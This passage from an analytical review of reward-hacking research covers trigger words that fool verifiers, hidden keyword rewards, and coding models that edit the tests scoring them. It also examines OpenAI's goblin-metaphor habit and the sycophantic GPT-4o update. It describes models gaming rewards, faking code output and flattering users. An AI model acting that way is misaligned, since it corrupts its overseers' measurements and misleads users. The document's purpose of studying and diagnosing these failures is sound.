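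J can't explain the collapse in the last row. That verifier never rejects a right answer, so J is 1 − FPR and can't fall below zero. The formula therefore predicts, at worst, no learning, but the model lost nearly all its ability. The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, and here a policy can make its wrong answers pass by including a particular word.

The two words had different effects because they came with different behavior. Models trained with "Certainly" put it at the start of mostly sound calculations. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response earned a reward of 1, so the rewards differed too little for the models to learn much from them, and accuracy stalled. Models trained with "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

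Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier. It is negative if those responses tend to be worse than the others. They trained about 60 copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The model whose phrase appeared in 12.8% of responses before training fell to 2% accuracy, while the one whose phrase appeared in 5.9% reached 89%. Overall, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear from responses. Each phrase had only one run, and the phrases differ in more than frequency.

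The same idea fits another experiment by Lv and colleagues, who rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning without checking the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to a peak of 70.2% because the phrases came with better reasoning. It then declined as the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space to answer.

A trigger has to be rewarded often enough to be worth using. When "python" worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When it worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model headed toward collapse and then partly recovered. Suppose responses with the word are always wrong. If the trigger works half the time, they earn 0.5 on average, while honest responses earn their own accuracy, which starts at about 0.2. Using the word earns more until honest accuracy passes 0.5, so the outcome depends on whether that happens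 before the word spreads to nearly all responses. If the trigger always works, honest responses can never earn more. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

The pattern held across three random seeds and with two other training algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO. The starting policy mattered more. Although its reward still contained the flaw, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

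The overall error rate would not have predicted these results. In one test, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts nearly right answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. The verifier then made fewer errors, but the models trained with it did worse.

### Hidden keywords and the claim about dynamics

Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and tools for training models, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that reward hacking is "a dynamics problem". The paper presents this as a complement to the usual view that hacking comes from badly specified rewards, though its conclusion describes reframing the specification problem as a dynamics problem.

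In its experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts that had to meet stated requirements, such as using exactly five sentences. The reward also contained a part that the prompt never mentioned:

$$(1-w)\times\text{visible score} + w\times\text{hidden score}.$$

The visible score measures how well the text meets the requirements. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains a chosen word, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise.

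To test the effect of starting frequency, Prime Intellect dropped the requirements and asked for a story about an ancient forest. It ran a separate experiment for each hidden word:

| Hidden word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
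| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are slow but not impossible.

The frequencies of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

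Rare words also took longer than steady growth would predict. The figures for "midnight" and "forgotten" imply that the odds of using a word grew by about 27% per step. At that rate, "Tuesday" would have needed only 27 steps. But training used 128 stories per step, so a word with a frequency of 0.16% would appear about once every five steps at first, and most early updates would have no examples of it to reinforce. The words also differ in how naturally they fit a forest story. A cleaner test would use one word and vary its starting frequency.

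Prime Intellect then kept the hidden word fixed and changed how the visible score worked:

| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half of texts contained the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
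| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The model learned the hidden word fastest when it could gain little or nothing from the visible task. The optimizer's settings stayed the same, but counting requirements differently changed the visible score, which is part of the reward. The experiment therefore tests how one part of the reward affects how quickly a model exploits another part, although Prime Intellect describes these as cases in which "the same reward function" led to different behavior.

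That effect may still have come through the optimizer, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose $w$ is 0.1 and half the texts in a group contain the word. If their visible scores are all equal, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, and texts with the word get an advantage 2 points higher than the rest. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the word, the gap in advantage is only about 0.54. Repeating the experiment with and without the division, while keeping the reward the same, would test whether these training dynamics contributed to the effect.

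The post does not report the number of random seeds, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be due to chance. Even large differences are hard to interpret. Telling the 1-billion-parameter model that it could optimize for any scoring pattern made the hack appear at step 51 instead of step 64. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the hack appeared at step 66 without this message but did not appear before training ended with it. The opposite effects could be due to model size or chance.

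Some of the runs don't meet this report's working definition of reward hacking either. When the visible score rose from 0.67 to 0.95, the model got better at its task and also picked up an irrelevant word.

### The same reward with different updates

The dynamics should matter most when a verifier pays equally for right answers and exploits, because the reward then gives no reason to prefer either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the exploits' share of accepted answers grows. Consider the simplest case, with one question and three kinds of response (right answers, exploits and rejected answers), each with its own adjustable logit. If their probabilities are $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$, the general result becomes

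$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_N\,(p_H - p_G).$$

With the same reward and algorithm, the exploits' share of accepted answers shrinks during training if 12% of responses are initially correct and 4% are exploits, but grows if those figures are swapped. In a neural network, correct answers and exploits depend on shared parameters, so learning to give correct answers can also make exploits more or less likely.

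Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested how the availability of reward for honest solutions affects hacking. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them alter the tests that scored their code. Both models first tried to exploit this and mostly failed, then went back to solving problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they returned to the exploit and succeeded. Both models followed this sequence in all five random seeds.

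When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama still returned to it. Using easier problems changes the task as well as how much reward is available, so they also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to the exploit sooner.

This result supports Prime Intellect's claim better than its own experiments do. The limit left the verifier and the loophole unchanged, yet Phi began using an exploit that it had not used on the easier problems without a limit. The limit is not purely a change of optimizer, though, because ignoring a right answer has much the same effect as giving it an average reward.

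A more direct approach is to train on one flawed reward with several algorithms. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about images and should refuse dangerous questions. The reward was +5 for one stock refusal and −1 for any other response, whatever the question. The paper tested GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. A much larger model judged which responses were reward hacking.

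Depending on model size, 48% to 53% of responses were hacks with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. None of the three algorithms prevented the hack, and their ranking changed with model size. DAPO was about as bad as RLOO for the smallest model but had the lowest rate of the three for the largest.

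Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists because dividing by the spread of the rewards reduces the effect of extreme ones. In a group of eight responses with one stock refusal, the refusal's advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.65 under GRPO. But DAPO also divides by the spread and did no better than RLOO on the smallest model. Speed may also explain part of the difference, since RLOO reached high rewards fastest in the 2-billion-parameter runs and GRPO slowest. Comparing the algorithms at equal KL divergence would show whether GRPO is more resistant or only slower.

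### The same loophole with different starting policies

*Countdown-Code* tests whether earlier training prepares a model to hack. The model has to solve the Countdown number puzzle and can edit both the problem file and the file that tests the answer. The reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check, which the training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

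When the researchers trained eight models directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle, although the loophole was open to all eight. The researchers then fine-tuned the non-cheating models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After the same GRPO training, two of these models cheated in more than 80% of responses at the peak. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

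Fine-tuning also taught these models a lot about solving the puzzle honestly, so this comparison alone can't show that the cheating examples were responsible. To isolate the effect of those examples, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models trained on a larger share of cheating examples generally began to cheat earlier. For one Llama model, the share affected only how soon it began to cheat, and its final cheating rate was always about 80%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which was about 19% at the 5% share and 45% to 52% at the larger shares.

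A training set with no cheating examples would be a useful addition. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate was about 60% without any fine-tuning, higher than in any of these runs. The honest examples may have reduced its cheating while the cheating examples increased it.

The way the models cheated also suggests that the fine-tuning was a cause. Qwen2.5-7B, which cheated only after seeing the examples, almost always interfered with the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained without the examples, changed the problem.

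*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. Each kind has its own exploitable verifier, and a secure verifier shows which solutions really work. The researchers tried to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many forms of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

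The reason was probably not a lack of ability. The researchers fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 of the 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. So two models can be equally good at finding loopholes but differ greatly in how often they use them unprompted.

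Some apparent hacks in EleutherAI's training runs were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that weak tests had missed. Such verifier errors are common in real test suites, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies them in a suite already in use. Gupta and Joshi list one experiment in which errors from incomplete tests added 8.37 points to the training reward but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. Results from planted loopholes, which researchers often choose because a model can learn them, may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary verifier errors.

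### Which factors were necessary

A flaw in the reward was necessary for every hack in these experiments. Models trained with a perfect verifier didn't start using the triggers, and a model can't gain reward by changing its tests if it has no access to them. Prime Intellect is right that a flaw alone doesn't determine what happens, but that only makes dynamics an additional cause alongside misspecification.

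The starting policy also had to produce the exploit at least occasionally, and the instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced "python". In the keyword experiments, where nothing in the task discouraged the word, any starting frequency above zero mainly affected how fast the model learned the exploit. When an exploit led to wrong answers, as with the three-word phrases, a model that rarely used it at first could drop it altogether.

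How much reward the models could earn honestly determined whether Phi hacked within the training run, but for Llama it affected only when it hacked. The algorithm affected how much models hacked, but none of those tested prevented hacking. Random errors slowed learning and sometimes ruined it, but they created no exploit for the models to learn.

If training ends too early, a change that only delays a hack can appear to prevent it. A developer who had stopped the "copper" run after 20 steps would probably have concluded that the model was ignoring the hidden reward, yet by step 45 half of its stories contained the word. To claim that a change prevents a hack, investigators need to train well past the point where the hack appears without the change.

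## Goblins and flattery in deployed ChatGPT models

A company that notices odd behavior in a released product has to work backward from user traffic and saved training outputs to find the cause, unlike researchers who plant a loophole. The search is harder because many things changed at once during development, and retraining a large model to test each possible cause is expensive. OpenAI has described two such searches for ChatGPT, one for why it habitually mentioned goblins and the other for why it flattered users excessively.

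### Where the goblins appeared

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. With so much traffic, sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. But a new game or internet joke could explain it by leading users to mention goblins more often.

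A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. That makes a trend unlikely as the whole cause, but at least two other explanations don't involve training. The Nerdy personality's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", which might lead any model to mention goblins more. People who choose that personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

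Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This counts against the second explanation, because the same people were presumably still using ChatGPT, and if their interests had been the cause, mentions of goblins shouldn't have fallen. If former Nerdy users began to get goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI graphs the drop but doesn't give its size. The drop suggests that the prompt mattered, but it isn't evidence about the effect of training.

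Evidence from outside the company suggests that the prompt was not the whole cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from April 2026, quotes LM Arena, a site where users compare models. LM Arena had plotted the use of creature words in answers from successive GPT models and confirmed the phenomenon in its own traffic, which presumably did not include the Nerdy prompt.

The post's author then tried to elicit goblins directly by asking five GPT models simple questions, ten times each. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that human-feedback training was not the cause and leaned toward coding personas instead. But the habit concerned metaphors in longer explanations, which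 a one-word answer can't test. Ten answers without a goblin are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

### What the reward favored

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was the cause. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare the model's outputs for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

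If the reward had no tendency to favor the creatures, we would expect it to favor them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor of the creatures. Even with only 21 datasets, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time if the datasets were independent. When investigators compare many rewards, one may stand out by luck, but OpenAI already suspected personality training before it looked. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. However, the preference could be very small in each dataset, because the percentage reflects only its direction.

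Comparing outputs for the same task controls for the task, but not for other differences between the outputs. An answer that mentions a goblin probably has more jokes and metaphors than one that doesn't. The reward was meant to favor playfulness, so it might have scored such answers higher even if mentioning creatures had no effect on the score. OpenAI's statement that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" is therefore stronger than its comparison can support.

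Investigators could test whether the reward favored creature words by editing saved outputs and scoring them again with the same reward. For example, they could change "a little goblin in your code" to "a little glitch in your code" and check whether the score drops. The test needs no retraining, but OpenAI doesn't report running it. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, so investigators should also try swapping one creature for another and replacing whole metaphors.

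The right fix depends on the result. If the reward overrates creatures specifically, a developer could correct it by training it on edited pairs like these. If it overrates playful writing in general, suppressing goblins would probably just produce another tic. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward either, so the evidence can't separate misspecification from estimation noise. OpenAI also didn't measure whether the goblins made answers worse, so calling this reward hacking rests on a judgment that they were unwanted.

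### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions were in responses without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt alone can't explain the rise in samples that didn't contain it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

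Another cause, such as a second reward that scored creature mentions highly or a batch of training data full of creatures, could have raised the rate of mentions both with and without the prompt. The direct test is to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged. If mentions without the prompt still rose, the reward was not necessary for that rise. OpenAI reports no such run.

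Equal proportional growth also weakens the first clue. Suppose goblin mentions rise from 1% to 10% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Nerdy responses mention goblins 100 times as often as the others both before and after training. So this training doesn't create the concentration in Nerdy responses, which must come from the prompt itself or from earlier training.

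Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a habit learned under one persona spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned small models on answers that all mentioned a goblin. One of their training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with that prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts, so the habit mostly stayed with the prompt used in training.

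The order of training made a large difference. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three persona prompts:

| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin answers with the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Goblin answers without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

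Persona training raised the habit's rate under other prompts by about 22 points when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. Without that earlier stage, the rate under those prompts was only 0.4% after persona training.

The first row could fit OpenAI's account despite seeming to contradict it, because 97.5% of responses come from outside the Nerdy persona, so even a slight spread of goblin mentions to those responses matters. If 63.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.4% of all others mentioned a goblin, the others would supply about 20% of the mentions, compared with the 33% they supplied in ChatGPT.

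These models learned from examples rather than a reward, and every example contained a goblin, so the percentages may not carry over to ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning can also spread a behavior widely. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model using GRPO, with a programming prompt and a grader that the model could cheat. The model cheated in 49.8% of responses with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat.

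### Old answers as new training data

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could explain this. A reward leads a model to mention goblins more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them mentions goblins even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

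The loop is plausible, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that goblin examples without a persona prompt can make the habit general. But any large collection of text contains some goblins, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they were more common in this data than in earlier models' data, or how many came from model outputs. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause. Retiring a personality removes its prompt from the product, but the Nerdy reward may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training.

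OpenAI then removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. The table shows what would happen to goblin mentions in the next model if only the reward or only the data were sustaining them.

| Next model's training | Only the reward sustains the habit | Only reused outputs sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward kept, data unfiltered | High | High |
| Reward removed, data unfiltered | Low | High |
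| Reward kept, data filtered | High | Low |
| Reward removed, data filtered | Low | Low |

OpenAI made both changes, going from the first row to the last, where both explanations predict the same result. That was sensible for a company that wanted the goblins gone, but even a complete success would not show which change was needed. Testing the two middle rows would show this, and it could be done with short fine-tuning runs from a saved version of the model, which would cost much less than training a new one.

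OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction can hide the habit regardless of its cause.

Two later accounts repeat OpenAI's explanation with different degrees of confidence, and neither adds a new test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) presents it as what OpenAI thinks happened, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the Nerdy training "the culprit".

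### The flattering GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had to explain a more serious problem. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version of the model on April 28.

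OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported no test of that explanation. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update included changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

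Rolling back to the earlier version tested the effect of the update as a whole. If the extra flattery went away, the update had caused it, but the rollback can't show which change was responsible because it reversed all of them at once.

OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its pre-release evaluations included no test for sycophancy. Any one of the changes could have made the model flatter people undetected, so these results don't show that the flattery needed a combination of them. The A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, was also a poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the new model, which is close to what the new reward measured.

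*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions, each made in a slightly different way. They released the one that did best in the A/B tests, known internally as HH, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with it. After the release, teams examined how HH was made and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This conclusion is firmer than OpenAI's own, but the article doesn't describe an experiment that supports it.

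According to the investigation, GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also one of the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs-up reward was new in HH, it can't have caused the flattery in GG, though it may have strengthened a tendency that was already there.

### What saved models and rewards could show

OpenAI could have learned more about the flattery without any new training. It usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may have had saved models with each change alone. Three changes allow eight combinations, and the previous version, the three single-change models and the final update cover five of them. Running the same sycophancy test on all five would show whether any change was enough by itself. The most useful of the other three models would have every change except the new reward, but it would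 need to be trained.

Investigators could use saved rewards to test the claim that the main signal had lost influence. They could score the same pairs of answers under the old and new weights and count how often the preferred answer changes. As an invented example, suppose the main reward is 0.3 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering answer. The honest answer leads by 0.14 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.02 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Many changes toward flattery would support OpenAI's account but not prove it, because a policy may fail to learn what its reward favors.

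Saved checkpoints can also show when a behavior first appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. On one benchmark, which measures excessive validation and similar behavior in answers to personal questions, the models scored 41% to 53% after pretraining and 75% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed those scores by at most 4 points. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by 4.2 points on average.

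This weakens the common assumption that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least for these models. But comparing checkpoints can't show what preference training would have done to a less sycophantic model. One of the three models already agreed with users' stated opinions 91.8% of the time after fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy, but caution that this measure does not establish causes.

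Their results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, because they concern how sycophantic a model is overall, while OpenAI had to explain a jump between two versions. OpenAI also takes some of its example answers for fine-tuning from existing models. If those models had learned to flatter from people's ratings, a new model could pick up the flattery during fine-tuning, before any preference training of its own. To help test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on human-written answers and another on model-written answers to the same questions, provided the two sets were equally good and similar in style.
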